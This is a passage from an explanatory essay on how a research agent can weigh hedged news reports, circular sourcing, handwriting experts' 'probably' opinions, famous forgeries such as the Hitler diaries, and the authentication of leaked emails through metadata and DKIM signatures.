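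An agent also has to preserve hedges when it takes notes and writes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail to do so. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

They call this certainty distortion. Let *c*(*x*) be how certain a text *x* sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift in a rewrite is

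*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which *δ* isn't zero. A positive shift is inflation and a negative one is deflation.

The researchers could not measure *c*(*x*) directly from a text, so they estimated the direction of the shift by comparing texts. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite without saying which was which, and asked which conveyed the finding with more certainty. They asked twice, swapping the order, and counted contradictory answers as ties.

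The originals were 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained hedges or similar wording. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as *New York Times* news and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty.

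| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

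Most of the models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did each about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama deflated more than it inflated on radiology. The models distorted the most tentative sentences most, and every model except GPT-5.4 nano made between half and three-quarters of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain.

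Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but the distortion of radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each round had inflated 20% of the sentences still intact, the total would have reached 67%, so some hedges are probably much easier to lose than others.

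People often disagree about the judgement behind these percentages. When 129 people compared 240 of the text pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average opinion more closely than the typical participant did, but random errors in its answers would still make distortion look more common than it is. Such errors don't easily explain why most shifts went upwards, since the model didn't know which text came first.

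The five models are also small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Larger models gave mixed results on the news task. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.5% and GPT-5.4 46.1%. GPT-5.4 made only 15.1% of findings sound more certain, and made about twice as many sound less certain. The same judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings, although those writers had more context and different aims.

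Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, average distortion on the news task fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Inflation and deflation became roughly equal, but adding a needless "may" to another story doesn't make up for dropping one from the accusation against the minister.

All of these texts concern science or radiology, so they don't show how often a model would drop "according to two officials" from a political story.

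### From the searcher's notes to the report

A research agent may rewrite its sources several times before anyone reads the result. In a common design, a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" turns the notes into a report. A hedge in the original source reaches the reader only if all three keep it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems built along these lines. They measured citation recall, which is the share of the sentences needing a citation for which the sources provide support. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

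Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the outputs sampled. AI-Q's researcher, which combines material from several documents, made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. Even so, Hirsch and colleagues traced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About three in ten of the orchestrator's errors were statements its input didn't support, and the rest were missing or inadequate citations.

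They then replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the original pages. On a larger set of tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and the share of citations that were correct rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no real change in the quality of the reports. Each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain in recall could easily be chance. They didn't count lost hedges separately, but copying should help preserve them because it keeps words like "allegedly" in the text.

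Audits of finished reports have found similar problems. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools for *DeepTRACE* (2025). In GPT-5's deep research mode, 12.5% of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source, compared with 74.6% in YouChat's and 97.5% in Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with the same audit's finding that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. The two measures cover different sets of statements, and the language model that judged support agreed only moderately with human raters. All of these products have changed since then.

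*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the statement in only 39% to 77% of cases. Some of those failures may have been scored unfairly, because the test treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it.

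It is hard to notice when a hedge has been dropped from a news report's claim. A reader who clicks on the citation for "the minister ordered the payment" will find a working page about the minister and the payment, and may miss the "allegedly" in the fourth paragraph.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that keeps searching for confirmation of a leaked letter may find more articles but describe them less accurately.

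### Five outlets, one source

The most damaging hedge to lose may be "according to". Suppose an unnamed treasury official tells a newspaper that the minister ordered the payment, and four other outlets pick the story up:

- The newspaper: "The minister ordered the payment, according to a treasury official."
- A broadcaster: "The minister ordered the payment, the newspaper reports."
- A news site: "The minister ordered the payment, according to media reports."
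- A magazine: "The minister reportedly ordered the payment."
- A blog: "The minister ordered the payment."

The next day, the newspaper writes that "several outlets" have reported the payment. This is circular reporting, in which copies of a claim appear to confirm it.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and one anonymous official's word has a likelihood ratio of 3. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on counting correctly.

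| What the agent assumes | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the minister ordered the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 3⁵ = 243 | 98% |
| One source and four copies | 3 | 43% |
| One source, plus a second official whose partly separate knowledge has a ratio of 2 | 6 | 60% |
| One source, and four outlets that each tried to confirm the story and failed | 0.72 | 15% |

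If the agent counts five sources, the claim's probability is well above a threshold of 0.9, but if it counts only one, the claim is more likely false than true.

The last row shows when "could not independently verify" becomes evidence against the story. Suppose each of the four outlets had a 30% chance of confirming a true story and no chance of confirming a false one. All four would fail with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24 if the story is true, and with certainty if it is false. Their failures therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.24, which multiplied by the official's ratio of 3 gives 0.72. But if all four failed because the treasury refused to speak to anyone, they count as one failure with a ratio of 0.7, and the probability that the story is true is 34%. If the outlets never tried to confirm the story, that probability stays at 43%.

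To count sources correctly, an agent has to trace each claim to its origin and use one likelihood ratio per origin, however many outlets repeat the claim. The broadcaster makes this easy by naming the newspaper. If the searcher's note shortens the broadcaster's sentence to "the minister ordered the payment", the attribution is lost and the broadcaster looks like a second source. The magazine's "reportedly" gives no origin, so the agent has to compare the magazine's quotations, figures and mistakes with the newspaper's. Unless the magazine has details the newspaper lacked, the safest assumption is that it copied the story.

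The blog is the most dangerous of the five because it is furthest from the official but has no hedge. An agent that prefers clear statements would choose it as the best evidence. If the agent then repeats the blog's sentence in its own report and another agent finds it, that report can add to the circular sourcing.

### Testing the three views on hedged reports

A single strict standard of proof protects an agent from circular reporting, because repetition never counts as proof. But the agent would also leave unresolved many true stories that only an anonymous official could have revealed.

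An agent that sets its threshold by how much harm an error would do would treat the hedged report as weak evidence, count each original source once, and compare the resulting probability with the threshold. At 43%, the accusation stays unresolved, but a single "reportedly" might be enough to accept a claim that a film studio has delayed a release. The weakness of this approach is that the likelihood ratio assigned to a newspaper's "appears" is usually a guess.

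An agent that leaves the verdict to readers would report the hedge and where it came from. This works only if the agent preserves the hedge in its own writing and readers understand it as the reporter meant it. The findings of Belem and colleagues and of Wintle and colleagues give reason to doubt both conditions, though quoting the original words would avoid most of the risk that the agent changes the hedge.

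None of these studies tested how often hedged claims turn out to be true, and that test would best decide between the three views. A researcher could search news archives for several thousand hedged claims that court judgments, released records or retractions later settled, and label each one by its kind of hedge and its origin. The same agent would judge each claim under both the strict rule and the cost-based rule, using only articles available on the day of publication. The claims should have been settled after the model's training ended, so that the answers aren't in its training data. A group of readers would see the same evidence with its hedges intact and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the researcher would compare those estimates with the same threshold.

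The cost-based rule should prove better if likelihood ratios estimated from half of the outlets also work on the other half. If they don't, the strict rule looks better, at least for serious accusations. If readers' probabilities prove as accurate as the agent's, the agent has little reason to choose a verdict for them. Finding a fair sample would be the hardest part. A forged letter that nobody exposes would be missing from the archive of settled claims, so hedged reports would probably look more reliable than they are.

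## How much an expert's "probably genuine" proves

Earlier calculations about the finance minister's letter used an invented likelihood ratio of 4 for the handwriting examiner's "probably". A large test of working examiners suggests a ratio of about 7. But nobody in that test was trying to imitate another person's handwriting, and forgery is the main worry with a leaked letter.

### How an examiner reaches "probably"

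An examiner compares the questioned writing with samples from a known writer. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart et al., 2022) describes the usual method, which has four steps. The examiner first studies each sample under magnification to judge whether it is an original, was written naturally and contains enough writing to compare. Next, the examiner puts the samples side by side and notes which features of the questioned writing also appear in the known writing. The examiner then weighs the similarities, differences and limitations and chooses a conclusion. Finally, a second examiner checks that conclusion.

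There is no generally accepted formula for the third step. People's handwriting varies with their mood, medication and the pen they use, and they can change its slant or style on purpose. The examiner therefore has to judge whether a difference between two samples falls outside one person's normal range, which is hard to do from a page or two of known writing.

In the United States, many examiners report their conclusions on a nine-level scale from the Scientific Working Group for Forensic Document Examination (SWGDOC, 2013). These are the levels from the middle upwards.

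| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Identification | The examiner has "no reservations whatever" that the known writer wrote it |
| Strong probability | The examiner is "virtually certain", but some critical feature or quality is missing |
| Probable | The evidence "points rather strongly" to the known writer but falls short of virtual certainty |
| Indications | The writing has few significant features, but those features agree |
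| No conclusion | The examiner doesn't lean either way |

The other four levels are the same conclusions in the opposite direction, ending in "elimination".

"Probable" is therefore meant to be stronger than "more likely than not". SWGDOC calls "indications" a very weak opinion and warns that if a report states only that the evidence "indicates" that someone wrote a document, some readers will take this for an identification. It tells examiners to add a phrase such as "may have" or "far from conclusive". An agent that omits the phrase from its notes reintroduces the risk of that mistake. SWGDOC also rejects "could have written", because it doesn't express a probability.

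The nine terms date from 1991, and laboratories may use all nine or only seven, five or three. On a shorter scale, "probably" may also cover cases that another laboratory would report as "strong probability", so an agent needs to know which scale the examiner used. According to OSAC's *Validation of standard for the expression of source opinions* (2025), no standardised scale has data on how accurately examiners use it.

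### What "probably" was worth in a large test

Hicklin and colleagues assigned 86 practising examiners up to 100 comparisons each, drawn from 180 sets, over about ten months. Each set contained one questioned sample, usually about half a page long, and one to five samples from a known writer. The examiners weren't told in how many sets the known writer had also written the questioned sample. They chose among five conclusions.

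Each likelihood ratio in the last column below is the percentage for the same writer divided by the percentage for different writers. These ratios aren't taken from the paper.

| Conclusion | Same writer | Different writers | Derived likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% | 17 |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% | 0.6 |
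| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% | 0.04 |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% | 0.04 |

What a ratio of 7 or 17 does to the probability that the minister wrote the letter depends on the prior.

| Prior probability | After "probably written" | After "written" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 10% | 44% | 65% |
| 50% | 88% | 94% |

In the test, 84.6% of the "probably written" conclusions were right. That figure depends on the share of comparisons that had the same writer, which was about 44%, so an agent can't read it as an 85% chance that the minister wrote the letter. If the share had been 10%, the same examiners' "probably written" conclusions would have been right about 44% of the time.

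SWGDOC's definitions suggest a large gap between "probable" and "identification", but in the test the definite conclusion was only about 2.4 times as strong as evidence as the probable one. An agent that requires a probability of 0.9 could accept a letter the expert called "probably written" if the prior was above 56%, and one the expert called "written" if the prior was above 35%. This is awkward for the strict view, because an agent that treats "written" as proof and "probably written" as no proof draws its line at a fairly small difference in the strength of the evidence.

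Opinions against authorship were stronger evidence than opinions for it. "Probably not written" was about 23 times more common when the writers were different than when they were the same, so it deserves almost as much weight as "not written". Even "no conclusion" was slight evidence that the known writer had not written the text.

On ENFSI's verbal scale, a ratio of 7 is "weak" support and 17 is "moderate". Examiners' words may overstate the evidence in other fields too. In the face comparisons analysed in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners reported "strong support" for one pair, although its calculated ratio was about 27, which is also "moderate" on ENFSI's scale. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms examiners.

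Handwriting examiners can fairly object that the test was hard, because Hicklin and colleagues paired different writers whose handwriting looked alike and left out pairs that examiners would find easy. "Probably written" should be worth more than 7 when the alternative writer is an official picked at random, whose handwriting probably looks nothing like the minister's.

Biedermann (2024), in *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, makes the more basic objection that ratios of this kind measure how examiners perform in general and ignore the features of the document in hand. A page full of unusual letter shapes and a short, ordinary note get the same ratio of 7 if the examiner says "probably" about both. A ratio based on the features of the minister's letter would be better, but an agent will rarely get one, because 76 of the 86 examiners in the test don't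 use likelihood ratios or other probability measures in their reports. The agent should treat the 7 as a starting point and adjust it for what it knows about the case.

### The argument over the error rate

Hicklin and colleagues count a conclusion as an error only if it is both definite and wrong. Their examiners wrongly said "written" in 114 of the 3,713 trials with different writers, a false positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that this is much too low and recalculates it in three steps:

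1. Leaving out the trials that ended in "no conclusion" gives 114 ÷ 3,166, or 3.6%.
2. Adding 147 wrong "probably written" conclusions gives 261 ÷ 3,166, or 8.2%.
3. Counting only the examiners who finished every comparison gives 217 ÷ 2,388, or 9.1%.

By the last figure, about one judgement in 11 wrongly implicated somebody. Kukucka reads the research as showing that jurors give "probably" conclusions as much weight as definite ones, and therefore includes them.

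Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, deny that the research shows this. They also say examiners couldn't choose their comparisons, so the ones who stopped early hadn't skipped the hard cases. They argue that merging "written" with "probably written" hides a difference examiners take care to express, and that no single error rate describes the results.

They also say that the second step should give 9.3%. Kukucka's count of 147 looks wrong. The published rate of 4.8% implies about 178 wrong "probably written" conclusions, and the 84.6% accuracy figure implies about 179. With 179, the calculation gives 293 ÷ 3,166, or 9.3%. The corrected figure is worse for the examiners than the one Kukucka published.

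Both sides have a point. An agent that turns a wrong "probably" into "the minister wrote the letter" makes a serious mistake, whatever the examiner intended. But the agent doesn't need to choose an error rate, because it can keep the five conclusions separate and use the ratio for each. If Kukucka's 147 were right, the ratio for "probably written" would be nearly 9 instead of 7, which would rarely change a verdict.

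### When somebody is trying to deceive the examiner

The test leaves out much of what makes the minister's letter difficult. The test included no signatures, and Hicklin and colleagues told the examiners that they knew of no disguised writing in the samples. The examiners worked only from digital images, and no second examiner checked their conclusions. When the samples came from different writers, the examiner only had to notice that two people's ordinary handwriting differed.

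The comparisons closest to forgery were those between twins. Examiners wrongly said "written" for 8.7% of these and 2.5% of the other comparisons between different people. If they recognised genuine writing at the usual rate, they would say "written" only about 6 times as often for genuine writing as for a twin's. Most examiners misjudged one pair, with 32 of 48 choosing "written" or "probably written" the first time they saw it. Including repeat viewings, the pair received 23 "written" conclusions, and in 19 of them the examiner had rated the comparison easy or very easy, so an examiner who finds a comparison easy is not necessarily more reliable.

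Results from research on forged signatures vary widely with the test conditions. In *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program*, Found and Rogers (2003) gave 20 government examiners original ballpoint signatures to compare with 21 specimens of one person's normal signature. Two academics produced the imitations freehand after practising the signature for a week. The examiners attributed 98.8% of the genuine signatures to the right person. They wrongly attributed an imitation to that person in two of their 3,360 opinions on the imitations.

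Those rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1,660, but that figure is unreliable. Both wrong opinions came from one booklet that examiners had completed together, so they were probably a single joint mistake, and a second such mistake would have halved the ratio. The test also included no traced signatures, and every comparison involved the same person's name.

Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues (2001), in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, also found that examiners declared only 0.49% of non-genuine signatures authentic, compared with 6.47% for laypeople. The examiners wrongly rejected 7.05% of genuine signatures. They were therefore at most 92.95 ÷ 0.49, or about 190, times as likely to declare a genuine signature authentic as a non-genuine one, and less if they left some genuine signatures undecided.

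Examiners did much worse in an online study, *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability* (Scurich, Angel and colleagues, 2024), in which 45 examiners from nine countries each made nine signature comparisons. On the simplest signatures, they did no better than novices. Their accuracy was 65% for one kind of signature, genuine or forged, and 73% for the other. Whichever figure applies to genuine signatures, a verdict of "genuine" has a ratio of only a little over 2. For more complex signatures, the same calculation gives ratios between about 4 and 16. Scurich and colleagues didn't intend to estimate error rates for real casework, but the minister's letter is also only an image on a screen, and some ministers have very simple signatures.

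The minister might also have disguised the writing to deny it later. Found and Rogers tested this by asking the specimen writer to produce signatures that looked like someone else's forgery. The examiners nearly always saw that something was wrong with these signatures, but in 418 of 420 opinions they wouldn't say who had written them. They recognised about 95% of the real forgeries as imitations, but almost never said that another person had written them. A report of "signs of imitation, author undetermined" therefore doesn't clear the minister. In the online study, examiners recognised only 11% of disguised signatures.

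Examiners can miss a forged handwritten letter, even though it gives them more to work with than a signature. Bird, Stoel and colleagues (2011), in *Skill Characteristics of Forensic Handwriting Examiners Associated with Simulated Handwritten Text*, used 100 pairs of samples, each with a questioned text that was either disguised or an imitation. Examiners often reached misleading or inconclusive opinions on the imitations. Neither practice nor having the same words in the victim's handwriting to copy from made a significant difference. But in *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015), the examiners never called a document an imitation when the known writer had written it. A finding of imitation is therefore more convincing than a failure to find one.

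Much of the examiners' skill seems to be knowing when to abstain. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* cites another study by Bird and colleagues, on genuine and disguised writing. Examiners were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% and undecided 23%. Novices were right more often (80%) but also wrong more often (12%). When they gave an answer, examiners were right about 95% of the time and novices about 87%. Novices might close some of that gap if they were told to answer only when very sure.

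Software can now produce convincing handwriting. OSAC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures* (June 2025) said that nobody had yet tested whether examiners can tell it from natural writing. The ratios above should not be applied to a letter that such software may have produced.

### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983, the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Adolf Hitler's private diaries. It had paid 9.3 million marks for 60 volumes. Konrad Kujau, a dealer who forged Nazi memorabilia, had written all of them.

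*Stern* had asked handwriting experts the year before to compare a sample of the new material with other writing that it presented as Hitler's. The examiners, from Switzerland, the United States and the German police, correctly concluded that the handwriting matched, but the comparison samples included forgeries from the collection of *Stern*'s reporter, which Kujau had also written.

The examiners' skill couldn't have prevented this mistake, and better examiners would have been even more certain of the match. Asking several of them didn't help either, because they all relied on the same bad samples.

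The risk is easy to add to the calculation. Let *q* be the chance that, if a document is forged, the comparison samples come from the same forger. Suppose examiners respond to such samples as they responded to pairs with the same writer in Hicklin and colleagues' test. The likelihood ratio for "probably written" is then

0.343 ÷ [0.343*q* + 0.048(1 − *q*)]

| Chance that the samples share the forger (*q*) | Ratio for "probably written" | Ratio for "written" |
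|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 17 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 7 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of contaminated samples removes more than half the value of a definite identification.

The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper also authenticated the diaries. He was an authority on Hitler's last days, but that didn't qualify him to judge paper, ink or handwriting. At the press conference announcing publication, he admitted he'd had second thoughts. Within two weeks, laboratory tests had shown that the paper contained a whitener that manufacturers hadn't used until after the war. There had been simpler clues too, such as the initials "FH" instead of "AH" that Kujau had stuck on the first volume.

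### The Gospel of Jesus's Wife

In September 2012, Karen King, a historian at Harvard Divinity School, presented a scrap of papyrus on which Jesus speaks of "my wife" in Coptic, the language of early Egyptian Christians. King suggested it was a fourth-century copy of an older gospel. In 2014, scientists reported that the papyrus was more than a thousand years old, though younger than King had thought, and that its ink resembled ancient ink.

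As far as anyone knows, those results were correct, and the text is still a modern forgery. The tests dated the papyrus and identified the type of ink, but they didn't show when someone wrote the text. A forger can buy a blank piece of old papyrus and make ink from soot.

How much a passed test proves depends on how careful the forger might have been. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of genuine fragments would pass these tests, and that 80% of forgeries would also pass if the forger knew to use old papyrus. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favor of authenticity. If the only alternative were a careless forger using modern paper, 1% of whose work would pass, the ratio would be 95. Even when a pass is weak evidence, a failure can be decisive, as with the diaries, which failed this kind of test because Kujau had used modern materials.

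Specialists in Coptic had doubts early on. The text seemed to repeat a typing error from an online edition of another gospel, and a second fragment from the same owner followed the line breaks of a book printed in 1924. In June 2016, the journalist Ariel Sabar identified the anonymous owner, a Florida man who had once studied Egyptology, and showed that the account of the fragment's past ownership was not credible. King then conceded that the fragment was probably a forgery.

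An agent that read only the laboratory results in 2014 should have written that the papyrus was old and that the tests had found no sign of modern ink. It might instead have written that scientists had found the gospel genuine.

### Four things to check about an opinion

An agent should find out what the expert examined, what they compared it with, who they are and which question they answered before it gives their "probably genuine" any weight. Each answer can greatly change how much the opinion proves.

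The examiner of the minister's letter saw only a scan. The original would have let them look for pen pressure, hesitation and tracing, and a low-quality scan may hide a signature pasted in from another document. The length of the letter matters too. ASB's *Standard for Examination of Handwritten Items* (2022), the American standard for these examinations, includes a check on whether there is enough material. An agent should look for that judgement in the examiner's report and lower the ratio if the examiner had only a line or two.

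The agent could ask the minister, but a denial based on the look of a scanned signature is weak evidence, even from an honest person. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, 100 people tried to tell scans of their own signatures from digital imitations. They disowned 59% of the imitations but also 44% of their real signatures, so a denial is only about 1.4 times as likely when the signature is an imitation as when it is real. A statement such as "I was in hospital that week" is much more useful because the agent can check it.

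The weight of an expert's "probably genuine" also depends on the samples used for comparison. OSAC defines these as items "known (or purported)" to come from a particular person, and the diaries show the danger of relying on purported ones. Samples from the minister's signed parliamentary papers are much safer than samples from whoever leaked the letter. In one group of comparisons, Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners correctly linked more of the samples by the same writer when they had five pages of known writing instead of one. Known writing with the same wording as the questioned sample also helped, so earlier payment orders would be good samples.

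In the large test, eight of the 86 examiners made 61 of the 114 false "written" conclusions, and one examiner was wrong in 13 of 17 "probably written" conclusions. Examiners with at least two years of supervised training were right 95.2% of the time when they said "written", compared with 89.6% for the rest. Adjusted for the mix of comparisons, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 26 and 11. Hicklin and colleagues found no similar link with years of experience, so an agent shouldn't give an opinion more weight because the expert has spent 30 years in the field.

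What "probably written" means also depends on the examiner's habits. Three of the 70 examiners who completed at least half the test never gave a definite conclusion, so "probably written" is the strongest opinion to expect from them. The same phrase may mean real doubt when it comes from an examiner who says "written" at every opportunity.

A second examiner's "written" adds less evidence than the first. When one examiner had correctly said "written", another agreed 60% of the time. When one had wrongly said it, another made the same mistake 7.9% of the time, well above the usual 3.1%, because some pairs are misleading to everyone. The second "written" therefore has a ratio of about 60 ÷ 7.9, or 8, and the two together have a ratio of about 130, rather than the nearly 300 that multiplying 17 by 17 would give. This assumes the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If they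 did, their agreement is weaker evidence.

A difference in wording between two examiners also matters less than it seems. Two examiners gave the same pair the same conclusion only 40.4% of the time, and examiners who saw a pair twice repeated their own conclusion only 68% of the time. Conclusions that differed were usually one level apart. One examiner's "written" contradicted another's "not written" in only 1.2% of comparisons, so an agent that finds such a contradiction should check whether the examiners saw different material.

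*Stern*'s examiners answered whether the same person wrote two samples, but readers of the diaries took this as an answer to whether Hitler wrote them. If the minister's examiner considered only whether another official wrote the letter in their normal handwriting, the ratio doesn't apply to the possibility that a skilled forger wrote it.

Biedermann points out that a court needs to know both where a trace came from and whether it is connected to the crime. For the same reason, the agent should apply the examiner's ratio only to the claim that the minister wrote the letter, not to the claim that the minister ordered the payment.

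### What would settle the weight of these opinions

Found and Rogers note that examiners can't learn how accurate they are from casework, because they usually can't find out for certain whether they were right. A better test would mix letters with known authors into the ordinary work of forensic laboratories, without telling the examiners which cases were tests. Some of the letters would be forgeries by skilled imitators. Some would arrive as originals and others as scans, and the examiners would report their conclusions on their usual scale.

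The test wouldn't have to be very large. In the Hicklin study, examiners said "probably written" about 34% of the time when the known writer had written the sample. If they also said it about 5% of the time for skilled forgeries, the verdict would be about 7 times as likely for genuine writing as for a forgery. If they said it 17% of the time, it would be twice as likely. With 200 forgeries, each judged once by a different examiner, the estimated rate for forgeries should be accurate to about 3 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second, which is enough to tell them apart. Separate figures for "strong probability" and "indications" would need a larger sample.

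Somebody would also have to record how often leaked letters prove genuine.

Until those results exist, an agent can run the calculation with both ratios. If half of similar letters are genuine, "probably written" gives a probability of 67% or 88%, both below a threshold of 0.9. If 70% are genuine, the probabilities are 82% and 94%, so the verdict depends on which ratio is right, and nobody has measured it. In that case, I think the agent should leave the claim open and say why. Both probabilities exceed the threshold only if more than about 82% of similar letters are genuine.

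## How much an unverified document proves

Handwriting examiners can't help with most leaked documents, which are emails, PDFs, screenshots and recordings that anyone with a laptop can make or change. Suppose an anonymous account posts an email in which the finance minister tells an aide that the payment went out on Tuesday. An agent has to answer three questions about it, in this order:

1. Where did the email come from?
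2. Has anyone altered it?
3. Is what it says true?

The probabilities multiply, as they did for the minister's letter. If the probability is 0.8 that the email came from the minister's account, 0.9 that nobody then altered it and 0.9 that the minister was telling the truth, the probability of all three is about 0.65.

### Where a document came from

A custody record lists everyone who has held a document, when they held it and what they did with it. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advise American judges who suspect an AI fake to ask for similar information: where the item originated, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what corroborates it. Their advice appears in a memo by Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts proposals for the committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence (U.S. Courts, 2026).

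Most genuine leaks come without a custody record, because the source could lose a job or go to prison, so a missing record is only weak evidence of forgery. The agent can still find out whether the newspaper knows who its source is and how that person got the email. A second copy from someone who has had no contact with the leaker is stronger evidence that the email is real. For example, if the aide's own inbox holds the same message, a forger would have had to plant it there too.

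Investigators can follow the Berkeley Protocol for material found online. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office launched it in 2020 for people who collect evidence of war crimes and other abuses. An investigator saves the web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page and any attached files, and records who collected them and when. The investigator also computes a hash, a short string derived from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so if the hash is the same a year later, nobody has altered the file.

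The protocol then divides verification into checks on the source, the file and the content. For example, an investigator might check the account's history, then the file's technical details, then whether the buildings in a video match the place it is supposed to show. An agent should automate the collection steps, because posts disappear. But this custody record begins only when the investigator saves the page, so the hash of a forged email shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was saved.

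### Whether anyone altered it

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a witness who spoke in a monotone and whose mouth didn't match the words. One video's metadata (information that a device or program stores with a file, such as its creation time and the equipment used) listed the camera as an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account depended on features introduced with the iPhone 15. The judge found that two exhibits were AI fakes and dismissed the case.

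Checking metadata mostly catches careless forgers, because free software can edit metadata and screenshots don't preserve it. Suppose the metadata fits the story for 90% of genuine files and 60% of forged ones. A good fit then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 in favor of authenticity. A bad fit has a ratio of 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, so it is much stronger evidence of forgery than a good fit is of authenticity.

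Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article Capra's memo quotes, trusts the device more than the file. A real photo on a phone sits among thousands of others, with file names in sequence and matching entries in the phone's records. A screenshot of a threatening message is probably fake if the phone's message database and backups have no trace of the message. This check can fail if someone photographs a fake image on a monitor, because the phone will store a genuine photo of it. An agent will rarely have the device, but it can find out whether anyone has examined it.

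Some cameras can now use a standard called C2PA to attach a signed record of when and how they took a picture. Most photos offered as evidence have no such record, so its absence is only weak evidence that a photo is fake.

Looking closely at the image is not a good substitute. The company NewsGuard removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Newer models may do better, but the fakes are improving too. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Shira Anderson, an OpenAI policy lawyer, told the evidence committee she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images.

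### How an email signature works

Email is often easier to check, because most large providers sign the messages they send. The system is called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, and its designers meant it to stop spammers from faking sender addresses. It would work like this for an email from the minister:

1. The ministry's mail system creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in the internet's directory of domain names.
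2. When the minister sends the email, the mail server computes a hash of the body.
3. The server puts this hash in a new header, along with a list of the other headers it is going to sign, such as the sender, recipient, date and subject. It then signs all of these with the private key.
4. The recipient's server reads the domain name in the signature and looks up the public key.
5. It recomputes the hash of the body and compares it with the signed one. If they match, it uses the public key to check the signature.

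Anyone who has the complete email file and the public key can check the signature years later. If the signature is valid and covers the whole body, a server with the ministry's private key signed exactly those words. A forger who changed "Tuesday" to "Monday" would change the hash and couldn't produce a new signature without the private key.

The signature identifies only the domain, so the email could have been sent by an aide who knew the minister's password, or by a hacker. The private keys used for signing can also become public. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green urged Google to publish its old ones so that thieves could no longer prove that stolen emails were genuine. If a provider did this, an old signature would prove something only if somebody had recorded it before the key became public.

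A failed check is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A mailing list that adds a footer will break the signature, and so will some programs that export emails. The ministry may also have replaced its key and deleted the old one, in which case the agent needs an archived copy of the old key. Nobody can check the signature from a screenshot. If a newspaper has the full file but publishes only a picture of the email, the agent should say that a decisive test is available and that nobody has reported doing it.

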